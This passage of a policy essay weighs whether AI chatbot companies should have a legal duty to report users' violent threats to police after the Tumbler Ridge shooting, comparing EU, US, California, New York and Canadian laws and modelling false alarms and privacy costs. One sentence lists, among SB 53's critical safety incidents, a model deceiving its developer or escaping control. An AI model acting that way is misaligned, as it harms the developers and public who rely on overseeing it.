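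Even for services that clearly provide hosting, the article leaves open which crimes it covers under national law and how companies should work out which country to inform. The European Commission's *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation* (2026) describes a seven-week consultation on both questions, which ended in January 2026. The answers could differ across the EU because each country has its own criminal law.

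EU countries set the penalties, which can reach 6 percent of a company's annual worldwide turnover. The act does not require general monitoring, so a company that never notices a threat has nothing to report under Article 18. The article does not specifically protect a company whose honest suspicion turns out to be wrong.

### The American duty to report child abuse material

The main American example of mandatory reporting is 18 U.S.C. § 2258A. Once an online provider has actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material, it has to send a report, as soon as "reasonably possible", to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The center runs a national tipline and passes reports to police in the United States and abroad. In 2024, Congress extended the reporting requirement to child sex trafficking and the enticement of children.

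As Van Dort explains, providers do not have to search for this material or monitor their users. A provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or up to $600,000 if it has fewer, with higher fines for repeated failures. A neighbouring section, § 2258B, protects companies from most lawsuits and prosecutions over their reports unless they act with malice or reckless disregard.

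This duty is easier to follow than a duty to report threats. An image of child abuse is usually illegal in itself, so a reviewer can identify it without predicting what its owner will do. Even within this statute, Congress made reports based on predictions optional. A provider *must* report apparent abuse material, but it *may* report facts that indicate only that an offence involving such material may be planned or imminent.

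Van Dort nevertheless proposes the statute as a model for other threats. Companies would send a tipline the content that their software flagged as a serious threat, and a body of experts would decide whether to tell the police. Unlike § 2258A, the proposal would require companies to report flagged content even if no employee had read the conversation. It would also take the referral decision away from the company, whereas under § 2258A a provider still judges whether material appears to show abuse.

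### When the danger comes from the model

Some newer laws require AI developers to report "incidents", but these are mostly failures of the developer's own technology. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

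The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, in specified ways such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a critical safety incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which can be the police, within 24 hours. This duty doesn't cover a user's plan to shoot his former supervisor, even if the attack is imminent, because the plan is not a critical safety incident.

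New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. A federal law could override both state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

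### American bills on dangerous conversations

State chatbot laws are more relevant but mostly concern danger to the user. California and New York require companies that offer companion chatbots to refer users who show signs of suicide or self-harm to crisis services. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, criticize both laws for covering only explicit expressions of suicide or self-harm. Neither law requires a company to respond to a threat against somebody else.

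Few legislators seem to have tried to fill that gap. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), a Future of Privacy Forum survey of state and federal legislation, lists six main kinds of requirement, including content safety, age checks and data protection, but not reporting to the police. The SAFE KIDS Act, a federal bill introduced in June, aims to protect children's safety and privacy (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026).

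The PAUSE Act, a California bill, is an exception that covers statements of intent or desire to harm oneself *or others*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) analyses the version that came before the committee in April. Companies would have to monitor conversations for these statements and judge them in context, not by keywords alone. After the first statement, the chatbot would show a warning and a crisis line number. After a second within 72 hours, it would stop answering until a person had reviewed the statements, chosen what to do and recorded the reasons.

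The PAUSE Act would require human review but let the company decide whether to notify the authorities. A court or regulator could later use the written reasons to see why a reviewer had closed a case.

### How the duties compare

| Law or bill | What triggers the duty? | What must the company know? | Who receives the report? | Deadline | Maximum penalty for not reporting | Protection for good-faith reports |
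|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill C-34, Canada (not yet law) | Nothing; guidelines would recommend reports | Guidelines would start from reasonable grounds to suspect a risk | RCMP, if the company chooses to report | None | None | None in the bill |
| Article 18, EU | A suspected crime threatening life or safety | Information that gives rise to suspicion | Authorities of the country concerned; otherwise home police or Europol | Promptly | 6% of worldwide turnover | None in the article |
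| § 2258A, US | Apparent child sexual abuse material, child trafficking or enticement | Actual knowledge | National clearinghouse | As soon as reasonably possible | $850,000 for a large provider's first failure | Yes, except for malice or recklessness |
| SB 53, California | A critical safety incident | That the incident has occurred | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority if life is in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Hardly relevant; the company reports on itself |
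| RAISE Act, New York (from 2027) | A safety incident | That the incident has occurred | The state | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Hardly relevant; the company reports on itself |
| PAUSE Act, California (April 2026 version) | Two statements of intent or desire to harm someone within 72 hours | Detection by the company's monitoring system | The company's own reviewer | Chat stops until the review | None for failing to tell the police; users can sue over a missing review | No outside report to protect |

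Only Article 18 would compel a company to tell the authorities that a user seems likely to shoot someone.

### Would OpenAI have had to report the account in June 2025?

By then OpenAI's staff had reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account, in which the user had reportedly described gun violence over several days. The account also contained the messages from May that the plaintiffs quote, in which she named a shopping mall, claimed access to firearms and wrote that she was going to carry out a shooting there. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the reviewers read those messages.

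Section 2258A did not require a report, because plans for a shooting are not child sexual abuse material. Article 18 did not require one either, because the user lived in Canada and no EU country was involved. The other laws and bills in the table were not in force.

Bill C-34 would not have required a referral, but it would probably have made ChatGPT interrupt her in May, when she wrote that she would attack the mall, and direct her to a person she could talk to. If the reviewers had read those messages, the RCMP guidelines would probably have recommended a report, because a named target, a claim to have guns and a stated intention surely give grounds to suspect a risk. OpenAI could still have declined to report her, but it would already have had to show the regulator that its criteria required a threat to be imminent, and the regulator could have objected months before the attack.

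If she had lived in Germany, and if ChatGPT counts as a hosting service, Article 18 would probably have required a report based on the May messages. The June messages alone are less clear, because scenarios involving guns might be fiction and a company could argue that they raised no suspicion of a *likely* crime. But some employees reportedly urged OpenAI to notify the authorities, so the company would find it hard to argue that nothing in the account was suspicious. The lack of a date would also have been a much weaker excuse for not reporting than it was under OpenAI's own threshold.

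SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not have required a report. Nobody had stolen or lost control of a model, and the catastrophes these laws cover don't include a shooting planned by a user, even one that kills many people.

The PAUSE Act would not have required a referral either, but it might have changed what the reviewers saw. It would protect only users in California. If she had lived there, two statements about attacking the mall within 72 hours would have stopped the chat until a person had read them in context. OpenAI would then have had a written decision about the May messages before its staff met in June to discuss the account.

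Under Van Dort's proposed law, OpenAI would have had to send the account to the tipline as soon as its software flagged a serious threat, and the company's managers would have had no say in what happened next. The experts might still have decided not to call the police. Van Dort concedes that mandatory reporting may not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it is unclear whether a threat is credible and imminent.

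## What would mandatory reporting cost in false alarms and lost privacy?

Almost no one who types something violent to a chatbot will ever attack anyone. A law that required companies to report threats would therefore send the police to many harmless people for each attacker it caught, even if the companies' software were very accurate. The number of harmless people reported per attacker depends on how rare attackers are and where the law sets the threshold for reporting.

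### A billion users and a hundred attackers

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a chatbot has a billion users and 100 of them are planning an attack. The company's software flags 99 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Such software would be remarkably accurate, but it would still produce about a million false flags along with 99 true ones.

Human review removes most of the false flags. If reviewers pass on 80 percent of the true flags and 0.1 percent of the false ones, the company refers about 79 attackers and 1,000 harmless people to the police, so roughly 7 percent of its referrals involve an actual attacker.

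If each flag took ten minutes to review, about 80 full-time staff could read them all. A large AI company could easily afford that, but each reviewer would come across only about one attacker a year. People who almost never find what they are looking for tend to start missing it, so a success rate of 80 percent is probably optimistic.

The share of referrals that would be right depends heavily on how many users are really planning attacks, which nobody knows. It would be 44 percent if there were 1,000 attackers among the billion users, but less than 1 percent if there were ten.

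A legislature cannot choose that number, but it can make the rule stricter or looser. In the table, the software and the 100 attackers stay the same, and only what happens after a flag changes.

| Rule after a flag | True flags referred | False flags referred | Attackers referred | Harmless people referred | Referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict review | 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 33% |
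| Review as in the example | 80% | 0.1% | 79 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Loose review | 95% | 1% | 94 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| No review | 100% | 100% | 99 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

Each looser rule catches more attackers but adds more false alarms for each additional attacker caught. Moving from strict review to the review in the example catches about 30 more attackers and adds 900 false alarms, or 30 per additional attacker. Moving from there to loose review catches only 15 more and adds 9,000 false alarms, or 600 per additional attacker. Under the values chosen for society in the earlier model of how likely an attack must be, it was worth accepting up to 100 false alarms to report one attacker. By that standard, only the first move is worth making.

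Loose review produces about 106 false alarms for each attacker it catches. That average looks almost acceptable only because it includes attackers the stricter rule would have caught anyway, who make up most of the total. A fine for missed reports pushes a company toward loose review if nothing discourages needless reports.

Some false alarms are still useful. The Florida user whom OpenAI reported for writing about harming an ex-girlfriend may never have attacked her, but police learned that he had been sending her anonymous messages. Others would involve novelists, people making bad jokes, and people who were briefly furious.

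Van Dort's proposed tipline, which would take serious flags without human review, could end up with something like the last row of the table. Its experts would have to sort the flags, and the state or its contractor would hold the private conversations of a very large number of harmless people.

### What companies do when they have to report

The American duty to report child sexual abuse material offers the best evidence of what happens to reports after companies send them. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers, and staff at online platforms and the national clearinghouse that receives the reports.

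The tipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023, up from 1.1 million in 2014. The clearinghouse judged only 49 percent of the 2022 reports actionable. The others lacked information the police needed or contained an image that many people had already shared and reported. An estimated 5 to 7.6 percent of American reports lead to an arrest. The rest are not necessarily mistaken, since several reports can concern one offender and the police never fully investigate many reports.

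Grossman and colleagues found that officers complained about the volume of reports but struggled most with choosing which ones to pursue. Two reports might each show that someone had uploaded a single image, and an officer couldn't tell from reading them which would lead nowhere and which would lead to a person who was abusing a child. Pursuing the reports that seem most serious doesn't always work either. An investigation that began with one uploaded image led to five arrests, including that of a man selling his own son for abuse.

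Platforms had reasons to report too much. One employee, whose company was new to the system, told the interviewers, "It's best to over-report, that's what we think," and then asked whether that was right. Another pointed to the fine for missing an illegal image, then $300,000, and the public anger that would follow. Some officers suspected that platforms marked cases as urgent so that the police would take the blame if a victim was harmed.

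Yet almost nobody interviewed wanted to abolish the duty. An officer in one state estimated that 3.8 percent of its 2022 reports led police to rescue a child or contact one who was being blackmailed with sexual images. *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) described several improvements to the system within months of the study.

A duty to report threats would produce far fewer reports, but each would probably be harder to assess because it would rest on a guess about what someone will do.

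Banks have a reporting duty that requires similar guesswork. American banks must file a suspicious activity report when a customer's transactions suggest money laundering or another crime, and they can be fined if they don't. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006) models how such fines affect reporting. In the model, the bank sees some evidence about a transfer, but the government sees only whether the bank filed a report. The government fines the bank for not reporting a transfer that is later prosecuted. It never fines the bank for reporting an innocent one.

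With no fine, the bank doesn't monitor transfers. A moderate fine makes it look for suspicious ones and report them. If the fine keeps rising, the bank also reports transfers it thinks are probably innocent, and in the extreme case it reports everything. The government then knows no more about which transfers to investigate than if the bank had reported none.

Takáts found that the American record fitted this pattern. Fines by the Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN, for failures to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and the number of reports climbed steeply. Money laundering prosecutions, however, had declined since peaking in 1999. This evidence is suggestive but far from proof, because investigators' priorities changed in many ways after the September 2001 attacks. Bankers' behaviour is better documented. According to *Fox tackles SAR proliferation*, a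 brief on the trade site Risk.net, a FinCEN director, William Fox, described "defensive filing" of reports on activity that "really is not suspicious", and thought the banks' motive was justified.

The problem has persisted, and Thomson Reuters counts more than 4.1 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, a record. PYMNTS's *FinCEN Offers Relief to Banks on ‘Overwhelming’ SARs Filings* (2025) describes guidance that FinCEN and the banking regulators issued that October to cut unnecessary filings. An article on the legal site Mondaq quotes a tax-crime investigator as saying, "If everything is important, then nothing is important." The investigator's colleagues in large districts download thousands of reports a month.

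Italian evidence is more encouraging. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not inspect. Inspected banks later filed more reports, both high-quality and weak, mainly when the inspection led to a reprimand or other action. The researchers all worked for the Bank of Italy, which carried out many of the inspections, but they had unusually detailed data.

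Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, were gloomier about Italy. Using figures for 2009 to 2012, they concluded that bankers were probably reporting too many innocent customers while missing fewer guilty ones. They had to infer the number of missed cases from a model, so their study is weaker evidence than the comparison of inspected banks.

Pressure on companies therefore seems to produce more reports almost everywhere, but whether the reports get worse depends on how the state applies that pressure. An inspector who reads a bank's files can object to careless reports as well as missing ones, while a fine for missed cases penalizes only the missing ones. Takáts suggests charging banks a small fee for each report to discourage needless ones. Charging a company for warning the police about a possible murder would be hard to defend in public, but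 a law could require some effort instead, by making a reviewer write down and sign the reasons for each referral.

Unlike the banks in Takáts's model, AI companies can send the police the relevant messages along with the warning. An officer who reads about the Ohio man's rifle and his question about the morning shift can judge the danger without relying on the company's assessment. But the child-abuse tipline also lets platforms send supporting details, and many platforms leave important fields blank.

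### Private thoughts and people who need help

Privacy advocates argue that a law requiring companies to pass on private conversations would do harm even if most of the reports were accurate, because everyone would know that someone might be listening on behalf of the police.

In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots*, Geist thinks a chatbot conversation is more like a text message than a social media post because normally only the user and the provider see it. Canada's previous online safety bill, which died in 2025, exempted private messages and, with a narrow exception for child abuse material, did not require companies to search for harmful content. The government had added these protections after critics attacked a 2021 plan for monitoring and rapid reports to the police. In his newspaper column, Geist warns that a reporting standard for chatbots could spread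 to emails, stored documents and virtually everything else people write.

In a report for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, Hannaford (2026) argues that people need to explore ideas in private before they can speak freely in public. Someone who fears being reported will avoid disturbing questions, including those a historian or crime writer has good reason to ask. He also argues that a mandatory reporting law would weaken section 8 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects people against unreasonable searches, because the government would obtain through a company information it could not lawfully collect itself.

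Taylor Owen, the McGill researcher who wants thresholds set democratically, answers that companies already monitor these conversations. "We just don't know how and by whom", he says in Osman (2026), *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*. With a law, users could at least know the rules. Canadians also seem to trust companies less than the government on privacy. Osman cites a survey in which 62 percent thought the government respected their privacy rights, while 40 percent thought businesses did.

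This answers only part of the objection. A user may reasonably mind the police reading a chat much more than the company reading it, since the company can close an account but the police can make an arrest. But the comparison with text messages has a weakness too, because a phone company carries messages between other people, while ChatGPT writes half of the conversation and its maker is responsible for what it contributes to a discussion of an attack.

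Some history supports the worry that a reporting duty will grow. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, told Osman that governments that can demand personal information always find another reason to want it. The US Congress widened the child-abuse reporting law in 2024, sixteen years after passing it. It added only grave crimes against children, but a legislature with other aims would already have a reporting system to expand.

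A law could limit the intrusion by splitting disclosure into two stages. Cheon and colleagues propose that companies send the police only the excerpts and identifying details needed to prevent the harm, and that the police go through legal process for anything more. This would meet part of Hannaford's demand for warrants. A warrant requirement can't replace the first report, because the police can't seek a warrant for a conversation they don't know exists.

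Fear of being reported could also keep people in distress from asking for help. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that fear of forced intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. They also cite a fall in visits to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about government surveillance. Hannaford points to a 2013 survey in which 16 percent of American writers said they had avoided writing or speaking about some topic.

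None of this research measured chatbot users, and mass surveillance by an intelligence agency is much broader than a duty to report threats to life. In the worked example, a harmless user has a one-in-a-million chance of being reported. But people react to the news, and an arrest over a "diary", as in the Florida case, may frighten many who would never have been reported. If 10 million users a year confide violent or suicidal thoughts and 1 percent stop (both figures are invented), 100,000 people lose an outlet, a hundred times the number of false referrals. Some of them might talk to a friend or a doctor instead, which could be better for them, but others would talk to no one.

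Legislators could reduce this harm by excluding self-harm from the reporting duty and directing those users to crisis services, as OpenAI's rule and Bill C-34 largely do. But some users may be a danger to both themselves and others. The man accused of the Florida State University shooting had asked ChatGPT about both suicide and the crowd at the student union. A workable rule would have to treat such a person as a danger to others without treating every suicidal user that way.

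### When the police come to the wrong door

A mistaken referral can do serious harm. Cheon and colleagues cite a warning that automated detection of suicide risk on social media can lead to police confrontations or unnecessary stays in a psychiatric hospital. The company may also identify the wrong person. One officer told Grossman and colleagues about frequent reports on accounts that looked hacked because they had several password changes listed. He felt obliged to investigate the owners anyway, and in a recent case the account had been hacked.

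Platforms should tell the police when a reviewer suspects that a message is fiction or that someone else used the account, because this would prevent some of these visits. Platform staff disagree about sharing such suspicions. One who had worked in law enforcement told his team to keep personal interpretation out of reports because a wrong guess could damage a prosecution, but another company was comfortable sharing its suspicions. The case for sharing doubts is stronger for threats, because an officer who reads "possibly a short story" may call before visiting.

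The law can also limit what happens after the visit. Cheon and colleagues propose requiring a judge's approval before a referred conversation can be used to punish the user for the conversation itself. They borrow the idea from an American law that restricts the use of drug-treatment records against patients. Prosecutors could still use the messages as evidence of another crime under the ordinary rules. This would protect someone who had only typed something terrible, while still letting the police take the threat seriously at the time.

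Police capacity is a further limit. Each report takes time officers could spend on other cases, and a child-abuse investigator told Grossman and colleagues that even ten of him would not be enough without people to run searches, conduct interviews and examine devices. A thousand false referrals a year, spread over many countries, would be few compared with the tens of millions of reports the tipline handles, but a threat to shoot someone tomorrow cannot wait in a queue. Police could probably absorb the 1,079 referrals in the worked example and perhaps 10,000, but certainly not a million, so a duty to report without human review would defeat its own purpose.

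Hannaford doubts that reporting would have helped in Tumbler Ridge. Citing The Globe and Mail, he writes that the police removed guns from the shooter's home in 2024 and returned them less than a month before the attack. But if OpenAI had reported her in June 2025, whoever decided to return the guns might have had a file about her conversations and a reason to refuse. It is unclear whether she used those guns, but the example shows that a report can be useful long after the police first respond to it.

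### When a company searches for the state

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment is an obstacle to mandatory reporting. It forbids unreasonable searches by the government, so officers generally need a warrant. It does not restrict a private company that searches its own service for its own reasons. But if a statute forces the company to search, or pressures it so heavily that the search is no longer really voluntary, courts may treat the company as an agent of the state. The search then usually needs a warrant, and a court can throw out evidence gathered without one.

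This is why the child-abuse statute requires platforms to report what they find but says they need not look. Grossman and colleagues write that the system would collapse if courts decided that the platforms' searches counted as government searches. Defendants have repeatedly argued that they do and lost, because the platforms searched voluntarily.

The rule also affects what the clearinghouse tells platforms and which reported files police can open without a warrant. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the clearinghouse was a government entity or agent. The clearinghouse has since been reluctant to tell platforms what to look for, even though some badly want advice, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*. Another appeals court held in 2021 that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file that nobody at the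 company has viewed. Two others have been more permissive when the file matches one that staff had viewed before. Of the actionable reports with files that went to regional police task forces in 2023, about 40 percent had no file marked as viewed by the platform or publicly available.

Reporting chatbot threats would raise similar problems. If a tipline received unread conversations, its experts might need a warrant to read them, which would be a serious flaw in Van Dort's proposal. Because California's PAUSE Act would require monitoring, a defendant could also have grounds to argue that the state had ordered the search.

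The risk that courts will exclude evidence is a smaller obstacle than it sounds if the aim is to prevent an attack. Excluding evidence from a trial does not undo a warning that has already reached the warehouse supervisor, and courts generally let officers act without a warrant in a real emergency. Exclusion matters more for prosecution. A reporting duty that saved the victim but made the attacker impossible to convict would be poor policy, especially if he was then released.

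### A duty limited to what staff have judged credible

A narrower law could avoid much of this by requiring a referral only when a company's own staff had reviewed a conversation and judged the threat credible. Companies would not have to scan anything, so the state-agent problem would largely disappear, and the police would receive only conversations a person had read. Emily Laidlaw, a University of Calgary law professor who supports regulating chatbots, told Osman that the government would have to define any threshold "very narrowly". Lior proposes a similar limit for lawsuits, but a statute could state the duty and the penalty in advance.

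In the worked example, such a law would add no false alarms if the reviewers kept judging cases as before and the company already referred everything they thought credible. It would mainly stop managers from overruling reviewers. If the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are right that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat, the law would have required a referral in June 2025. Whether it would have required one if OpenAI is right that nobody found credible and imminent planning depends on whether the law also required the threat to be imminent.

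The law would have the same loophole as Lior's proposal, since a company could avoid the duty to report by banning violent users automatically. It could also set its software to flag fewer conversations, or train reviewers to describe credible threats as "concerning". If the software in the example caught only half of the attackers, the company would refer 40 of them instead of 79 and still obey the law.

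Banks have faced this temptation. Gao, Pacelli and colleagues (2024) found in *Dirty Money* that banks under more pressure to make profits adopted laxer reporting policies and attracted criminal customers. Chatbot users can shop around too, and according to OpenAI, the Tumbler Ridge shooter said she would.

Evidence from the child-abuse tipline is mixed. Platforms' voluntary searches produce most of its millions of reports, and staff told Grossman and colleagues that removing such images was a business need. But Apple sent only 267 reports in 2023, and Telegram, a messaging service that did not search for the material, sent none. A platform employee said that without feedback from the police, companies either turn over anything or "bury your head in the sand".

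Companies probably have less reason to search for violent threats than for abusive images. An abusive image harms a platform and its other users as long as it stays there, while nobody else sees a private threat made to a chatbot until someone acts on it. A company might still look for threats because it fears a scandal, but if its legal duty to report began when an employee read the chat, its lawyers would have a reason to advise against looking too closely.

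Published counts of flags would make this harder to hide, because a sudden fall after the law took effect would need explaining. Inspectors could also sample closed cases to check whether staff had deliberately avoided the word "credible". The evidence from the Italian banks suggests that such inspections can improve reports as well as increase their number. American regulators would have to avoid dictating how much a company scans, since that could bring back the state-agent problem.

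The penalty should also apply to concealment, not honest error. A reviewer who read the Ohio man's messages and sincerely thought he was venting would not break the law by closing the file, but a manager who hid a colleague's written warning about the man would.

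## Should companies keep room to judge?

A law requiring companies to report every threat their staff judged credible would still let the staff decide which threats were credible. Some academics, governments and industry groups would give companies more discretion than that. They mainly worry that a legislature would write a worse rule than a company's own, and few of them claim that AI companies are especially trustworthy.

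### The case for flexibility

Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, thinks threats vary too much for a strict duty. Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious transactions. He considers those duties a poor model because a chatbot company would have to interpret language and predict what someone will do. Professionals find threats hard to assess even when they consider a person's intent, capability, inclination, psychiatric or criminal history, and access to weapons. A company usually has only the chat. If two men type the same words about a rifle and an old boss, a test based on the words would treat them alike, even if one is a hunter who will forget the grudge by morning.

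California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has made a similar complaint about fixed tests for AI models. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he vetoed a broad safety bill in 2024, objecting that it based strict standards on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting.

A second argument is that companies know their systems better than legislators do. The pseudonymous blogger arcanistzed, in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, supports Canada's Bill C-34 but complains that its chatbot provisions show little grasp of how companies build and control AI systems. Marc Miller, the minister behind the bill, has called chatbots an "evolving playing field" and said that researchers have studied them less than social media. Legislators could write a bad referral rule for the same lack of knowledge. Whether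 software can connect the Ohio man's rifle with his question about the morning shift depends on how the company stores and summarises conversations. A legislator who required human review of every chat that mentioned a weapon and a workplace would not know how many chats the rule covered.

Companies can also change a rule faster than a parliament can. In its 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the British government made this argument about AI in general, warning that rigid legislation could slow its response to new technology. OpenAI announced looser referral criteria 16 days after the Tumbler Ridge attack. Canada's government took four months to introduce a bill, and its official advice on calling the police may not appear until 2028.

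Fixed rules can discourage companies from reporting threats the rules don't cover. Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan argued in *Going by the Book* (1982) that officials who enforce rules to the letter can make businesses resentful and unwilling to do more than the rules demand. If a statute required reports only when a user named a victim, a weapon and a date, a company's lawyers would question reporting anyone else, especially where privacy law restricts disclosure.

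The last argument is about small firms. Arcanistzed points out that a small company that builds its chatbot on someone else's model can adjust the instructions and filters but probably cannot retrain the model. President Donald Trump argued in a December 2025 executive order that a patchwork of state AI laws makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, likewise told California that its new auditing laws could further fragment regulation.

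Human review costs less at a smaller company. If a chatbot had a million users and the same hypothetical error rate as the billion-user chatbot described earlier, its software would raise about 1,000 false flags, which one person could read in a month. But the company would spend almost as much as a large one on keeping someone on duty at all hours and on staff who know each country's privacy law and whom to call there.

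### What the case for flexibility leaves out

OpenAI's letter to Canada's AI minister implies that, under its old criteria, a user had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would call the police. That test was about as rigid as anything a legislature might have written. A company with many reviewers and users needs a checklist like this, or two reviewers will treat the same message differently. The executives who could rewrite the checklist therefore had flexibility, but a reviewer looking at an alarming account that mentioned no date did not.

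A statute can leave room for judgment. The European duty to report threats to life starts from a suspicion, and California's courts required therapists to use reasonable care. Calgary law professor Emily Laidlaw wants the police to hear about real concerns even when an attack is not imminent. But she also said, in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), that a legal baseline would probably "not differ very much" from the policy OpenAI already had. If she is right, Parliament could turn OpenAI's mistake into law and would then have to pass another act to correct it.

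Diab is right that reviewers can lack context, but this is as much a problem for a company's own rule as for a statutory one. A reviewer who cannot tell a hunter from a killer will have the same trouble under OpenAI's policy as under a legal duty. If anything, the lack of context is a reason to pass uncertain cases to somebody who can find out more.

The speed of OpenAI's response is less impressive given that it announced the new criteria eight months after it banned the account, when eight people had died and ministers were threatening to legislate. It had begun the revision before the attack, but nobody outside the company could see the work or speed it up. A company that can loosen a rule in 16 days can also reverse the change just as quickly. A regulator could preserve most of the advantage of speed by letting companies make urgent changes at once and reviewing each one within a month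 or so.

Companies' expertise is a better reason to let them apply a rule than to let them choose it. They know which signals their software can detect and how often it is wrong, but they know much less about violence. *The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy Reveals Canada's AI Regulation Failure* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) describes the people who made the assessment at OpenAI as software engineers and content moderators, not forensic psychologists. Nor can any kind of expertise settle how many false alarms are worth accepting to stop one attacker.

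The worry that companies will treat a legal minimum as a ceiling is reasonable, but companies also set ceilings for themselves. No law set OpenAI's threshold in June 2025, yet the company went no further than its own threshold required. Companies also sometimes do more than the law requires. American law does not require platforms to search for child abuse images, but their voluntary searches produce most of the reports.

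Small firms have the strongest claim to different treatment, but exempting them would let banned users move to their chatbots. Bill C-34 would address this by letting the cabinet extend it to risky smaller chatbots. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws supports having one national rule rather than none. OpenAI itself has asked for national rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists testing, independent assessment and incident reporting among the company's requests. Those rules would depend on a model's capabilities, so Congress could adopt all of them without changing the referral threshold.

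### Between a free hand and a fixed rule

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a middle course in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They thought a regulator should start with persuasion and, if a company did not cooperate, escalate through warnings and fines to criminal charges and the loss of its licence. They expected most companies to cooperate early to avoid the harsher penalties.

"Enforced self-regulation", one of Ayres and Braithwaite's proposals, is the model for supervised self-regulation. The company writes its own rules, and its compliance staff do most of the checking. The regulator audits the compliance staff and can punish the company for breaking its rules. If managers overrule the compliance staff, the head of compliance must tell the regulator, and commits an offence by not doing so. Ayres and Braithwaite feared that regulators would grow too friendly with the companies,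 so they proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a place in the negotiations, and the right to go to court if the regulator would not.

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer favour requiring each company to study its own hazards, write a plan and keep records that an inspector can check when companies differ and results are hard to measure. Food producers in many countries work this way, identifying the points where contamination could occur and monitoring them. A government can instead tell companies which equipment or method to use, which works if the companies are much alike, or set a target for results, which works if inspectors can measure the results cheaply.

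Threat referral fits that third situation well because people use a companion app and an office assistant for different conversations, and nobody can count the attacks that referrals prevented. But the approach needs closer enforcement where a company's interests differ from the public's, because a company can write an excellent plan and ignore it. A plan may also achieve little, as with the chemical industry's certified safety programme, which had no discernible effect on emissions.

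### Publish the rules and count the referrals

A transparency duty changes the least. Bill C-34 largely follows Geist's proposal for published standards and yearly totals. Geist's *Everything All At Once* describes the bill's approach as improving transparency now and deciding later whether that is enough.

If OpenAI had been required to publish its criteria in early 2025, a psychologist could have objected that people who plan attacks do not always announce a date. Journalists could have asked why a rival's rule was looser. OpenAI might then have changed its threshold before the attack, although no one could have forced it to.

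If companies publish the criteria in full, a dangerous user could learn what to leave out. Companies could instead publish the general standard and give only the regulator the list of signals. Geist's proposal has a larger weakness, which it shares with the safety plans under Bill C-34, in that it doesn't require companies to count closed cases. It would work better if companies also had to record two easily collected numbers: how many users staff reviewed but did not report, and how many times a manager rejected a recommendation to call the police.

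### Have a regulator approve the rules and read the files

Under supervised self-regulation, OpenAI would submit its escalation rules to a public regulator before using them. The regulator could reject a rule that threats be escalated only if the user names a date, ask how staff trace banned users, or demand evidence that the software catches threats presented as fiction. After approving the rules, its auditors would read a random sample of closed cases and referrals, and could object to careless reports as well as missed ones.

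If a reviewer recommended referring the man in Ohio and a manager disagreed, the manager could still close the case. But the head of the investigations team would have to send the regulator the recommendation and the manager's reasons, perhaps within a day. The reviewer might still be wrong, but a manager concerned about publicity would have to write down a better reason and expect the regulator to read it.

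Bill C-34, as published by the Parliament of Canada, would let inspectors demand documents and let the new Digital Safety Commission order a company to comply with the act. It does not give the Commission an explicit power to approve referral criteria, so the Commission probably could not order a company to fix a terrible referral threshold.

The bill's protection for employees has a similar gap. Section 66 lets a company's employee who makes a submission ask the Commission to keep their identity secret. But the submission has to come from "a person in Canada" and concern either harmful output from the chatbot or the company's duties under the act. An investigator in San Francisco who thought a manager had wrongly refused to call the police might meet neither condition.

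Outside researchers would not fill the gap either, because they could not use the bill to reread closed cases and say which ones they would have referred to the police. The Commission could give accredited researchers access to some company data, but the inventory of data they could request leaves out users' conversations. The bill also forbids companies to tell researchers the circumstances in which they notified the police.

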